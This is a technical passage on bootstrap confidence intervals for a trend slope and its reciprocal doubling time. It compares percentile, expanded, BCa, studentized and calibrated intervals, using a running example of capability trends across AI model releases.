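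Using a small number of draws can even improve coverage. Lee (2000), in *Nonparametric confidence intervals based on extreme bootstrap percentiles*, proposes reporting the range from the smallest to the largest bootstrap estimate and choosing the number of draws to give the desired coverage. In a large sample with a symmetric estimate, the true value is about as likely as any of the B draws to be the lowest of these B + 1 values, so it falls below the range with probability 1/(B + 1), and above it with the same probability. Coverage is then 1 − 2/(B + 1), which is 95% for 39 draws. Lee also adds a correction for skewness.

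Adding draws to this interval raises its coverage because the range can only grow. But the interval is unstable, so two analysts who each draw 39 slopes from the same twelve AI models will report noticeably different intervals. Hesterberg's 10,000 draws are meant to prevent this.

### A ceiling on coverage

In very small samples, no choice of quantiles can bring coverage up to 95%. This is clearest for a mean, because a resampled mean always lies between the smallest and largest observations. If all the observations happen to be above the true mean, every resampled mean is too, and the percentile interval misses the true mean whichever quantiles are used.

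For normal data, each observation has an even chance of being above the true mean. All n are above it with probability 1/2ⁿ, and all are below it with the same probability. A percentile interval misses the mean in both cases, so Wang and colleagues conclude that its coverage can't exceed 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With five observations the limit is 93.75%, so no percentile interval can have true 95% coverage. With ten the limit is 99.8%, which no longer rules out 95% coverage.

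Skewed data lower the ceiling on coverage. In an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, 63% of observations fall below the mean. Five observations all fall below it about 10% of the time and all above it less than 1% of the time, so coverage cannot exceed 89%. BCa intervals also stay within the range of the data, which limits their coverage in the same way (Owen, 2025, *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*).

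The same argument applies to slopes, but the ceiling on coverage depends on the resampling method. Under case resampling, each new slope is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of observed points. The whole interval therefore lies above the true slope if every pair gives a slope that is too steep. This happens only if the errors increase from each date to the next. Six independent errors have 720 possible orderings, of which one is fully increasing and one fully decreasing, so the ceiling is 1 − 2/720, or 99.7%. It is 98.3% for five points and 91.7% for four. With six AI models, this ceiling is not a problem, but case resampling has other problems.

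Residual resampling is more restricted. In the six-model version, the steepest possible slope arises when the largest residual is assigned to all three late dates and the smallest to all three early ones. That slope is usually only about 3.1 bootstrap standard errors above the estimate, or about 2.5 ordinary standard errors, because the bootstrap standard error is too small. Even an interval that included every slope the procedure could produce would contain the true slope roughly 94% of the time. With twelve evenly spaced points, the extreme slopes are more than five bootstrap standard errors from the estimate, which leaves room for a wider interval.

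### The expanded percentile interval

Hesterberg's repair is to choose quantiles further out. The expanded percentile interval is as long as the t interval when the bootstrap estimates follow a bell curve. For a mean, it replaces the 2.5% quantile with the 0.86% quantile for ten observations and the 1.59% quantile for twenty, with matching changes at the top. For a slope with raw residuals, the corresponding formula is

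adjusted tail = Φ( −t × √(n/(n − 2)) )

where t is the multiplier from the t interval and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The multiplier corrects for uncertainty about the scatter and the square root corrects for narrowness bias. If the analyst has already rescaled the residuals, the square root has to go, or the interval will correct for narrowness twice.

| Points on the trend | Lower quantile, raw residuals | Lower quantile, rescaled residuals |
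|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| 10 | 0.50% | 1.06% |
| 12 | 0.73% | 1.29% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 1.78% |

In the running example with raw residuals, the analyst reports the range from the 0.73% to the 99.27% quantile. These are about the 73rd slopes from each end of the 10,000 sorted slopes, instead of the 250th. If the slopes are close to normal, the interval returns to 0.200–0.300.

Moving the quantiles outward widens the percentile interval and keeps the doubling-time interval exactly the reciprocal of the slope interval. An analyst could also widen each interval by multiplying the distance from the estimate to each end by the same factor, but the two intervals would then no longer be reciprocals.

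The correction is exact only for normal data, and real errors are never exactly normal. Hesterberg defends it by pointing out that the t interval has the same limitation, and people use its larger multiplier anyway because it helps in practice. Long-tailed errors would need an even larger correction, so a partial correction is better than none.

Expanding the interval greatly improves coverage for a mean, but Hesterberg finds that coverage is still poor with five observations. He attributes this to the extra variability from estimating skewness with so little data. Coverage is also limited because a percentile interval for a mean cannot extend beyond the smallest and largest observations. With five observations, the adjusted quantile is 0.10%, and only one resample in 3,125 consists of five copies of the smallest value, so the expanded interval spans almost that full range. Even the full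 range covers the true mean only 93.75% of the time.

A six-point trend has the same difficulty. The 0.03% quantile should lie 3.4 bootstrap standard errors from the estimate, but the most extreme possible bootstrap slope is usually closer than that. The wild bootstrap has only 64 sign patterns, far too few to give a meaningful 0.03% quantile. With so few points, the ordinary t interval is better.

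Expanded quantiles are also risky with case resampling, because they depend even more than the usual quantiles on resamples that contain only two or three distinct AI models.

An alternative that takes more computation uses the data to determine how far to move the quantiles. *Calibrated Percentile Double Bootstrap* (2015) applies this idea to regression slopes. A double bootstrap resamples each resample to estimate how often a percentile interval covers the original estimate. The analyst then raises the nominal level until the estimated coverage reaches 95%. The method was designed for regressions that violate the usual assumptions, where the paper reports that all the traditional intervals have considerably worse coverage. However, Lee points out that even a calibrated interval can't cover more often than the range from the smallest to the largest bootstrap estimate.

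For a slope with evenly spaced dates and roughly normal errors, the expanded interval mostly reproduces the t interval but takes more computation. It is more useful for estimates that have no simple standard error formula, such as the slope of a fit that gives outliers less weight. It corrects only the interval's length and does not adjust for median bias or for skewness in the population.

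## What the BCa and studentized intervals correct

The expanded percentile interval corrects only the length of an interval. If an estimate is usually too low, or its distribution has a long tail on one side, the two ends of the interval need different adjustments. Bradley Efron proposed two intervals that adjust the ends differently. The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated), from 1987, uses the same bootstrap estimates as the percentile interval but takes different quantiles as its endpoints. The studentized interval, which Efron suggested in 1979, divides each bootstrap error by its own standard error. Hall (1988) examined seven bootstrap methods in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* and judged these two the most promising.

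### How BCa chooses its quantiles

DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, set out the method. For a trend slope, the steps are:

1. Find the share of bootstrap slopes that lie below the fitted slope b, and convert it to a normal score: z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share). This is the bias correction.
2. Leave out each of the n points in turn and refit the line. Call the resulting slopes b₍₁₎ to b₍ₙ₎ and their average b̄. The acceleration is

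   a = Σ(b̄ − b₍ᵢ₎)³ / ( 6 × [Σ(b̄ − b₍ᵢ₎)²]^(3/2) )

3. Calculate two quantile levels:

   lower level = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) )

   upper level = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ + 1.96)) )

4. Report the range between those two quantiles of the bootstrap slopes.

If half the bootstrap slopes lie below b, z₀ is zero. If a is also zero, the levels are Φ(−1.96) and Φ(1.96), or 2.5% and 97.5%, so BCa gives the percentile interval.

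The bias correction enters each formula twice because a biased estimate shifts the percentile interval twice. Hesterberg gives the example of an estimate that is too high by 0.2 standard errors on average. A correct 90% interval would extend from 1.84 standard errors below the estimate to 1.44 above it. The percentile interval instead extends from 1.44 below to 1.84 above, because the bootstrap estimates average another 0.2 standard errors above the original estimate. Moving both endpoints down by 0.4 standard errors, twice the bias, corrects the interval.

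The acceleration, a, measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes. In an example from DiCiccio and Efron, a is 0.105. If the true value were 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, the standard error would be 17% larger. The estimate would then be only 1.40 of those larger standard errors below the true value, so the interval has to extend further up.

That example uses immune-cell counts for 20 HIV-positive patients before and after a year of treatment. DiCiccio and Efron estimate that the variance is 1.68 in the direction in which the data spread most. Of 2,000 bootstrap estimates, 1,179 were below 1.68, so z₀ is 0.226. For a 90% interval, BCa uses the 15.7% and 99.5% quantiles instead of the 5% and 95% quantiles. The BCa interval runs from 1.10 to 3.18, compared with 0.80 to 2.55 for the usual normal interval.

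### The skewness of a slope

How much BCa changes a slope interval depends on how skewed the slope is. Write dᵢ for the distance of each release date from the average date and εᵢ for the error at that date. The error in the fitted slope is then a weighted sum of the individual errors:

b − true slope = Σdᵢεᵢ / Σdᵢ²

Suppose the errors are independent, with the same variance σ² and the same skewness γ. The third moments of independent errors add up, so the third moment of the slope is γσ³Σdᵢ³ / (Σdᵢ²)³. Its standard deviation is σ / √Σdᵢ². Skewness is the third moment divided by the cube of the standard deviation, which gives

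skewness of the slope = γ × Σdᵢ³ / (Σdᵢ²)^(3/2)

For evenly spaced dates, each date after the average is matched by one equally far before it, so Σdᵢ³ is zero and the slope has no skewness, however skewed the errors are. In the uneven version of the example, Σdᵢ³ is −139,455 and (Σdᵢ²)^(3/2) is about 389,000, so the slope has −0.36 times the skewness of the errors. The AI model at month 0 alone accounts for 87% of Σdᵢ³. An unusually good early model lowers the slope, so errors with a long upper tail give slopes with a long lower tail.

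With even spacing, BCa has almost nothing to correct. Under residual resampling, drawing the same residuals in reverse order reverses the sign of the slope's error, and both orders are equally likely. The bootstrap slopes are therefore symmetric around b, and z₀ differs from zero only because the number of draws is limited. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of z₀ is 0.0125, and an error of that size moves the ends of the interval by about 0.025 bootstrap standard errors.

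The acceleration, a, should also be zero, but its estimate from twelve points rarely is. Leaving out one AI model changes the slope by dᵢeᵢ / ((1 − hᵢ)Σdᵢ²), where eᵢ is the model's residual and hᵢ its leverage, so the estimate depends mostly on a few residuals near the two ends of the trend. In the running example with normal errors, it is typically about ±0.06. This shifts both ends of the interval in the same direction by roughly a × 1.96², or 0.23 bootstrap standard errors. Because the shift is unrelated to the true slope, it lowers coverage by about half a percentage point.

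For a trend with evenly spaced dates, BCa is thus the percentile interval with some added noise. It keeps the normal multiplier of 1.96 and does not correct narrowness bias, so its coverage with twelve points is about 89% or 90%. NIST's *bootBCa manual* warns that BCa intervals tend to miss the true value significantly more often than they should in samples as small as about ten.

An analyst could add Hesterberg's expansion to BCa, and Hesterberg has said he plans to make this the default in his software. But expansion makes it more important that the acceleration, a, is accurate, because the shift a causes grows with the square of the multiplier. The shift is about 3.8a for an ordinary 95% interval, but after expansion it is 6.0a for twelve points and 11.6a for six.

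### The sign of the acceleration

The leave-one-out formula for the acceleration was designed for a random sample of whole observations, which case resampling imitates. When the dates are fixed and unevenly spaced, and the errors all have the same distribution, the correct acceleration has the opposite sign from the formula's value.

DiCiccio and Efron give a general expression. To a good approximation,

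a = −(skewness of the estimate + skewness of its t statistic) / 6

where the t statistic is the estimate's error divided by its estimated standard error. For the mean of skewed data, Hesterberg notes that the t statistic is twice as skewed as the mean, in the opposite direction. A sample with several very large values has a high mean and an even more inflated standard error. If the mean has skewness s, the acceleration is −(s − 2s)/6 = s/6, and this is what the leave-one-out formula estimates.

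A slope, by contrast, is uncorrelated with its standard error. A large positive error increases the estimated scatter by about the same amount at any date, but it raises the slope if it comes late and lowers the slope if it comes early, so these effects cancel across the dates. The t statistic therefore has the same skewness as the slope, and the acceleration is −(s + s)/6 = −s/3. Hall (1989) derived this value in *Unusual Properties of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals in Regression Problems* and showed that BCa then agrees very closely with the basic interval, which is the mirror image of the percentile interval.

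The table shows the consequences for the uneven version when the errors have a skewness of 1. The distances are in standard errors. The calculation uses the leading skewness term and assumes the analyst knows the scatter and skewness, so it leaves out the missing width.

| Interval | Reach below fitted slope | Reach above fitted slope | Entirely above true slope | Entirely below true slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
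| Symmetric, ±1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Percentile | 2.13 | 1.79 | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| BCa, a = s/6 | 2.63 | 1.54 | 0.1% | 7.0% |
| BCa, a = −s/3 | 1.80 | 2.11 | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Basic | 1.79 | 2.13 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Resampling residuals and then computing the acceleration from leave-one-out slopes makes the imbalance worse. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true slope then lie below it, making progress look too slow. The basic interval does badly for skewed repair times, but here it misses about equally often on each side because the slope's standard error does not change with the slope.

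In practice the analyst has to estimate the skewness, and an estimate from twelve residuals is imprecise. Twelve draws from a normal distribution, which is symmetric, typically have a sample skewness of about 0.55 in one direction or the other. A true skewness of 1 is less than twice that, so a large part of any correction will be noise.

### The studentized interval

The studentized interval, or bootstrap-t, follows the logic of the ordinary t interval but replaces the t table with quantiles calculated from the data. For a trend slope with residual resampling:

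1. Fit the line and record the slope b and its standard error SE.
2. Create an artificial dataset by adding randomly drawn residuals to the fitted line.
3. Fit a new line. Record its slope b* and its standard error SE*, calculated from the new line's own residuals.
4. Calculate t* = (b* − b) / SE*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the t* values, q₂.₅ and q₉₇.₅.
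6. Report the interval from b − q₉₇.₅ × SE to b − q₂.₅ × SE.

The upper quantile sets the lower end of the interval. If t* behaves like the real t statistic, then in 95% of samples

q₂.₅ < (b − true slope) / SE < q₉₇.₅

Solving for the true slope reverses the inequalities and gives the interval in step 6. A large positive t statistic means the fitted slope is far too high. If such values are common, the true slope may be well below b, so the interval must extend further below b.

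In DiCiccio and Efron's example, the correlation between patients' cell counts before and after treatment is 0.723. In 2,000 resamples from a fitted normal distribution, the studentized statistic had 5% and 95% quantiles of −1.38 and 2.62. The studentized 90% interval therefore extends 2.62 standard errors below the estimate and 1.38 above it, from 0.45 to 0.87. The exact interval for normal data is 0.47 to 0.86, so the symmetric normal interval, 0.55 to 0.90, is too high at both ends.

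Skewness can matter even in a large sample. For the mean of 1,664 telephone repair times, Hesterberg's studentized interval extends 0.646 below the estimate and 0.762 above it. The percentile interval extends 0.683 below and 0.718 above, so the difference between its two sides is only about a third as large.

### Why studentizing restores the width

The percentile interval is too short partly because it treats the observed scatter as the true scatter. The studentized interval accounts for uncertainty in the scatter by computing a new standard error, SE*, for each resample. Some resamples draw mostly small residuals, so their SE* is too small, as the standard error from a real dataset sometimes is. Dividing by a small SE* gives a large t*, so the t* values have longer tails than the bootstrap slopes. Student's t distribution has longer tails than the normal distribution for the same reason,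 but the bootstrap estimates the tails from the resamples instead of taking them from a t table.

The narrowness bias cancels out in the studentized interval. Resampling raw residuals makes the bootstrap slopes vary too little, but it makes SE* too small in the same proportion, so the ratio of each slope's deviation to its SE* is unaffected. The analyst then multiplies the quantiles of that ratio by the original SE, which has the correct divisor of n − 2. Enlarging every residual by the same factor before resampling would therefore not change the interval.

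With evenly spaced dates, the studentized interval should be close to the ordinary t interval. Reversing the order of the drawn residuals changes the sign of t* but not its size, so the two quantiles of t* are equally far from zero, apart from simulation noise. Hall's formulas also imply that the multiplier hardly depends on the shape of the residuals' distribution. With twelve points, raising the residuals' kurtosis (a measure of how long the tails are) by 1 changes the multiplier by less than 0.01, to the order of Hall's approximation.

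If the errors are normal, the studentized interval can at best match the t interval, because its multiplier is estimated from twelve residuals, while the t interval's comes from theory. When the dates are unevenly spaced, chance skewness in those residuals also affects the studentized interval, as it does the percentile interval.

### Where studentizing fails

The studentized method divides by each resample's standard error, so resamples with a standard error close to zero produce very large t* values, which can make the interval far too long. DiCiccio and Efron warn of this, especially in nonparametric resampling. They consider BCa more cautious because, when it errs, it tends to stay too close to the ordinary normal interval.

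Case resampling makes the problem severe in short trends. In the six-model version, SE* is zero and t* is infinite in the 2% of resamples that contain only two different AI models. Another 23% contain only three and give very little information about scatter. The outer quantiles of t* come largely from these two groups. Residual resampling keeps all six dates in every resample, and SE* is zero only when the drawn residuals fall on a straight line, which is very rare.

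Studentized intervals can also be unstable when the estimate has no formula for its standard error. The analyst then has to bootstrap each resample to find its SE*, and some of these SE* values will be very small by chance. In *Calibrated Percentile Double Bootstrap For Robust Linear Regression Inference*, McCarthy, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a studentized method of this kind was sometimes erratic, particularly in small samples. They also cite Hall's 1988 concession that his preference for studentizing loses much of its force without a stable variance estimate.

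Studentizing can't correct a standard error that is based on a wrong assumption. If the AI model at month 0 in the uneven version has twice the scatter of the others, the ordinary standard error is typically about 30% too small. Residual resampling produces datasets without this unequal scatter, so the studentized interval keeps most of the error. An analyst who suspects unequal scatter should use the wild bootstrap with the robust standard error, both in the original fit and in every resample, although that standard error is erratic in short trends.

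Unlike the percentile and BCa intervals, the studentized interval also depends on the scale of measurement, so studentizing a slope and studentizing its doubling time give different ranges. DiCiccio and Efron say the method seems to work best for quantities such as means, where changing the true value shifts the distribution of the estimate without changing its shape. A slope with fixed dates also behaves this way.

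### What Hall proved about slopes

Statisticians compare intervals by how fast their coverage errors shrink as the sample grows. An interval is first-order accurate if the difference between the actual and nominal miss rates on each side is proportional to 1/√n, and second-order accurate if it is proportional to 1/n. Quadrupling the sample halves a first-order error and quarters a second-order one. To be second-order accurate, an interval has to account for bias, skewness and the scale of measurement.

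A two-sided interval misses too often on one side and too seldom on the other, so the 1/√n errors at its two ends cancel. The overall coverage error is therefore usually proportional to 1/n, even for simple methods. This cancellation can hide a serious imbalance between the two sides, like the one in the percentile row of the table above.

Slopes are a special case. Hall's 1989 paper considers a straight trend with fixed dates and independent errors that all have the same distribution, which need not be normal. The proofs also require a reasonably smooth error distribution without extremely long tails, and dates that spread out on both sides of their average. Under residual resampling, the coverage errors for a slope are then at most of these sizes:

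| Interval | Miss rate on one side | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, ±1.96 | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Percentile | 1/√n, or 1/n if the dates are nearly symmetric | 1/n |
| Basic and BCa | 1/n | 1/n |
| Studentized | 1/n^(3/2) | 1/n² |

In most other problems, the studentized interval's errors are proportional to 1/n in both columns. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (He, Lam and Yan, 2026) reports that the error in overall coverage can be proportional to 1/n² if the analyst makes the interval symmetric around the estimate. Hall showed that, for a slope, the ordinary version with a separate quantile for each endpoint also has an error proportional to 1/n².

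The improvement occurs because the distances dᵢ add up to zero, which makes the slope's error uncorrelated with the estimated scatter and removes several terms from the coverage error. The height of the line lacks this property, so an interval for the trend value on a particular date, such as the typical capability of AI models released today, has only the usual accuracy, even if it comes from the same fit and resamples.

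Hall found that the results also hold for the slopes in a regression with several predictors. They hold for random dates too, provided the errors are independent of the dates and the analyst resamples dates and residuals separately. If the analyst resamples whole points because the errors may depend on the date, the studentized interval's overall coverage error is again of order 1/n.

Navidi (1989), in *Edgeworth Expansions for Bootstrapping Regression Models*, reached a more general but weaker conclusion. As the sample grows, the bootstrap in linear regression is always at least as good as the normal approximation and sometimes better, depending on how the predictor values are spread.

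### Why a better order need not win with twelve points

An order of accuracy describes how fast an error shrinks as the sample size n grows, but doesn't give the constant that multiplies that rate. With twelve points, an error of 0.5/n is about 4 percentage points, and an error of 10/n² is about 7. The interval with the better order has the smaller error only if its constant is less than twelve times the other interval's, and Hall's theorem doesn't give the constant for the studentized interval.

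Hall gives the leading term of the coverage error for the basic and BCa intervals. For normal errors and a 95% level, this term is a coverage shortfall of 0.51/n, which predicts 90.8% coverage with twelve points and 86.6% with six. Direct calculation for a percentile interval with raw residuals, which has the same length, gives 89.6% and 82%. In samples this small, the leading term misses part of the error, and the theory behind the orders of accuracy leaves out the later terms.

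Hesterberg also notes that a first-order interval can outperform a second-order one in a small sample if it deals better with effects proportional to 1/n, such as narrowness and uncertainty about the scatter. The t interval accounts for both of these effects but not for skewness, whereas BCa accounts for skewness but for neither of these effects. For evenly spaced dates, the slope has no skewness to correct, so BCa has lower coverage with no offsetting benefit.

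The t interval for a slope is also less sensitive to skewed errors than its reputation suggests. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, derived the leading coverage error of the t interval for a mean:

coverage error ≈ (0.117/n) × (0.14κ − 2.12γ²)

where γ is the skewness of the data and κ their excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution. Exponential data have γ = 2 and κ = 6. The formula then gives −0.89/n, a shortfall of more than 7 percentage points with twelve observations.

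Hall's expansion allows the same calculation for a slope. With twelve evenly spaced dates, the skewness term disappears and the kurtosis term is tiny, so the leading coverage error when the regression errors are exponential is about +0.06/n, or half a percentage point of extra coverage. With unevenly spaced dates, the extra coverage is about 1.2 points, but almost all the misses are on one side, with nearly 4% of intervals lying entirely below the true slope.

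A studentized interval is therefore most useful for a trend with unevenly spaced dates and clearly skewed errors, where it can balance misses above and below the true slope. It needs enough points to show the skewness, and a dozen is seldom enough. For evenly spaced dates, it is mainly a check on the t interval, and a large difference between the two is a reason to look for an outlier or a resampling mistake.

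### Calibration with a double bootstrap

The calibrated percentile interval deals with bias, skewness and width together. McCarthy and colleagues calculate it in five steps:

1. Draw 2,000 resamples from the data and fit a slope to each.
2. Draw 2,000 further resamples from each of those resamples, and fit a slope to each of these too.
3. Pick a pair of quantile levels, such as 1% and 99%. For each first-level resample, check whether the range between those quantiles of its second-level slopes contains the original slope b.
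4. Adjust the levels until 95% of the ranges contain b.
5. Apply the adjusted levels to the first-level slopes and report that range.

Calibration treats the original slope, b, as the true slope and each first-level resample as a dataset. Because the analyst knows b, they can count how often the intervals cover it. If a percentile interval with raw residuals covers b only 90% of the time across the resamples, it probably covers the true slope about 90% of the time too. For twelve points and roughly normal residuals, calibration with residual resampling should therefore choose a quantile near the 0.73% given by the expanded interval formula.

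McCarthy and colleagues used case resampling. They proved that, for random x values, the overall coverage error is proportional to 1/n², compared with 1/n for conventional methods. The 1/n² rate holds even when the true relationship is curved and the scatter is unequal. Their smallest simulated samples had 32 points.

Resampling cases at two levels discards much of the data in a short trend. A first-level resample of twelve AI models typically contains about eight different ones, and a second-level resample contains only about six. In the uneven version, the AI model at month 0 is missing from 51% of second-level resamples and from 35% of first-level ones. The calibration therefore relies on slopes from datasets that are much less informative than the original.

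Calibration can also require very extreme quantiles. DiCiccio and Efron calibrated a fast approximation of BCa, again for the largest variance in the patients' cell counts. To get an upper limit with 95% coverage, they had to use a nominal level of 99.4%, which raised the limit from 2.56 to 3.08. They call such a large correction worrisome, although the new limit is much closer to the 3.25 they obtained by assuming normal data.

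In principle, an analyst can calibrate the interval again with a third level of resampling. Hall, in *On the Bootstrap and Confidence Intervals*, showed that each further level removes another term of the coverage error. But each level also multiplies the number of fits. Two levels of 2,000 resamples already take four million fits, which is manageable for a straight line but not for an estimate that takes a minute to compute.

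He and colleagues reduce this computation for the studentized interval when there is no formula for the standard error. Their studentized cheap bootstrap uses very few inner resamples, for example five, to estimate each SE*. With 10,000 outer resamples, it needs about 60,000 fits instead of the ten million needed for 1,000 inner resamples each. A standard error based on five values is very noisy, but the noise is predictable because in large samples the ratio follows Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of inner resamples, regardless of the number of data points. Taking the quantiles from the outer resamples then gives the same order of accuracy as full studentizing.

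Using few inner resamples saves computation but makes the intervals longer. With five, the multiplier is about 2.57 in a large sample, and the average interval is roughly a quarter longer than one with a well-estimated standard error. The method suits estimates that are slow to compute and have no standard error formula. An ordinary trend slope has a formula, so full studentizing needs only one fit per resample.

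## The skewed distribution of an estimated doubling time

Symmetric errors in the slope produce asymmetric errors in the estimated doubling time. If the true slope is 0.25 doublings per month, overestimating it by 0.125 makes the doubling time 1.3 months too short, while underestimating it by the same amount makes the doubling time 4 months too long.

Astronomers have the same problem when they measure distances to stars. A star's parallax is its small apparent shift as the Earth orbits the Sun, and the star's distance is the reciprocal of its parallax. *Gaia*, a European space telescope, has measured more than a billion parallaxes with roughly normal errors, so much of the recent work on reciprocals of noisy measurements comes from astronomy.

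### From slope to doubling time

With fixed dates and independent normal errors of equal variance, the fitted slope b has a normal distribution centred on the true slope β. Call its standard deviation τ. The fitted doubling time is D = 1/b. Near a slope of s, a narrow range of slopes of width w becomes a range of doubling times of width w/s². The probability is the same but covers a different width, so the density of D at a doubling time d is the density of the slope at 1/d, divided by d²:

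g(d) = 1 / (d² τ√(2π)) × exp( −(1/d − β)² / (2τ²) )

The distribution's shape depends only on the slope's relative standard error, c = τ/β. The table compares the running example, the six-model version and a four-model version. The four-model version has releases at months 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the same scatter of 0.8 doublings. The true doubling time is four months in all three.

| | Running example | Six-model version | Four-model version |
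|---|---|---|---|
| Relative standard error of slope, c | 0.089 | 0.255 | 0.477 |
| Peak of the density (months) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Median (months) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Middle 95% of fitted doubling times | 3.4 to 4.8 | 2.7 to 8.0 | 1.8 to 22 |
| Chance of more than 8 months | practically zero | 2.5% | 12.9% |
| Chance of 0 to 2 months | practically zero | 0.004% | 1.8% |
| Chance of a negative value | practically zero | 0.004% | 1.8% |

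With six AI models, a fitted doubling time is hundreds of times more likely to be over twice the true value than under half of it. Doubling time is inversely proportional to the trend's slope, as a star's distance is to its parallax. *Estimating distances from parallaxes. II* (2016) describes the distribution of distances as skewed even when the parallax has a relative error of 0.2, and the slope fitted to six models has a larger relative error.

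The median barely changes because taking reciprocals reverses the order of positive numbers without changing which one is in the middle. A fitted doubling time is too long when the fitted slope lies between zero and the true slope, which happens almost half the time. Only negative slopes shift the median, and they lower it by just 2% even in the four-model version. The reciprocal of the fitted slope is therefore a reasonable estimate of the doubling time, about as likely to be too long as too short.

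### An average that does not exist

D has no mean, and therefore no variance, because large values are too likely. For a large d, the chance that D exceeds d is the chance that the slope lies between 0 and 1/d, which is roughly f(0)/d, where f(0) is the slope's density at zero. Doubling d therefore only halves the chance. If we split the tail into ranges that each end at twice their starting value, every range adds about f(0) × 0.693 to the mean. There are infinitely many ranges, so the sum grows without limit. In the same way, the sum over negative values falls towards minus infinity.

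Giles (2011), in *its all in moments*, points out that with normal errors, the reciprocal of a least-squares coefficient has no mean, so it makes no sense to ask about its bias. It has no standard deviation either, so Giles considers it pointless to estimate a standard error.

How much this matters depends on c. In the running example, zero is 11 standard errors below the true slope, and no practical simulation would draw a slope near it. In the four-model version, f(0) is 0.37. The longest of 10,000 simulated doubling times then has about an even chance of exceeding 5,000 months, and a single value of 5,000 months raises the average by half a month. The average and standard deviation therefore depend on one or two draws. A bootstrap always produces finite values for both unless a resampled slope is exactly zero, so the problem isn't visible in the output.

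When c is small, analysts can still describe the bulk of the distribution. Write the fitted slope as b = β(1 + cz), where z is a standard normal error. Then

D = (1/β) × (1 − cz + c²z² − c³z³ + …)

The average of z² is 1, so the average of D is about (1 + c²)/β, an upward bias of about c² as a fraction of the true doubling time. The main random term is −cz, so the standard deviation is about c/β. In units of 1/β, the leading part of the third central moment is 3 × c² × c² × 2 = 6c⁴, where 2 is the average of z²(z² − 1). Dividing by the cube of the standard deviation, c³, gives a skewness of about 6c.

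| | c | Bias, c² | Skewness, 6c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven version | 0.044 | 0.2% | 0.3 |
| Running example | 0.089 | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| Six-model version | 0.255 | 6.5% | 1.5 |

The bias in the running example is about one day. The six-model figures are less reliable because the next term of the bias, 3c⁴, adds 1.3 percentage points. Further terms shrink at first but eventually grow without limit, however small c is, because the true mean doesn't exist. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, calls such figures "pseudo" values, which describe the distribution after cutting out slopes close to zero.

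*The Curious Problem of the Normal Inverse Mean* (Ghosh, Chatterjee and Datta, 2024) discusses an estimator that reduces the upward bias. For a doubling time, it is b/(b² + SE²), which is the usual estimate divided by 1 + c², with c estimated as SE/b. For the six AI models, it gives 3.8 months instead of 4.0. But the correction fails when the slope is poorly known, because once the fitted slope is less than one standard error above zero, a flatter slope gives a shorter doubling time, which reaches zero when the slope does.

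Zaman (1981), in *Estimators Without Moments*, argues that whether to use an estimator without moments depends strongly on how an analyst weighs errors of different sizes. Squared error gives enormous weight to rare, very long doubling times. An analyst who cares about the median, or about how often an interval contains the true value, doesn't need the estimator to have a mean or variance.

### Three intervals for a doubling time

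Analysts commonly convert the uncertainty of a slope in one of three ways. The delta method treats the reciprocal as a straight line near the estimate, which gives the doubling time a standard error of SE/b². The interval is

1/b ± t × SE/b²

where t is the multiplier from the t interval. Another approach applies the delta method to the logarithm of the doubling time, whose standard error is SE/b, and converts back. The interval then runs from (1/b) ÷ exp(t × SE/b) to (1/b) × exp(t × SE/b), so it reaches the same factor above and below the estimate. The simplest approach is to take the reciprocals of the two ends of the slope interval.

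| 95% interval (months) | Running example | Six-model version | Four-model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 3.2 to 4.8 | 1.2 to 6.8 | −4.2 to 12.2 |
| Delta method on the logarithm | 3.3 to 4.9 | 2.0 to 8.1 | 0.5 to 31 |
| Inverted slope endpoints | 3.3 to 5.0 | 2.3 to 13.7 | no upper limit |

Any of the three intervals would do for most purposes in the running example, but in the six-model version their upper ends differ by a factor of two. Only inverting the endpoints keeps the exact coverage of the t interval.

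The delta-method interval also misses mostly on one side, by falling below the true doubling time. When the fitted slope is too steep, the fitted doubling time is too short and its standard error, SE/b², is too small, so the interval can end before it reaches the true value. When the fitted slope is too flat, the interval is longer and usually still contains the true value. The next table gives the miss rates for an analyst who knows the true scatter and can use 1.96 as the multiplier.

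| | Running example: interval too low | Running example: interval too high | Six-model version: interval too low | Six-model version: interval too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 4.4% | 0.6% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Delta method on the logarithm | 3.4% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Inverted slope endpoints | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Doubling-time intervals that are too low make progress look faster than it is. In the running example, the delta method's overall coverage is 95.0%, which does not show the imbalance between intervals that are too low and those that are too high. In the six-model version, every interval that misses the true doubling time is too low.

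This qualifies a rule of thumb from Franz, who simulated ratios of two averages. Franz recommends the delta method and ordinary bootstrap intervals only when the denominator's relative standard error is below one third. The denominator here is the slope, and the six-model version meets this condition. But Franz's simulations measured how often intervals contained the true ratio, not whether those that missed it were too high or too low.

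A slope interval that is slightly too short can make the upper end of the doubling-time interval much too low. If the slope interval extends m standard errors on each side of the estimate b, and c is the standard error divided by b, the doubling-time interval runs from (1/b)/(1 + mc) to (1/b)/(1 − mc). The upper end grows without limit as mc approaches 1. It is twice the estimated doubling time when the margin is 50% of the slope, 3.3 times the estimate when the margin is 70%, and 10 times when the margin is 90%.

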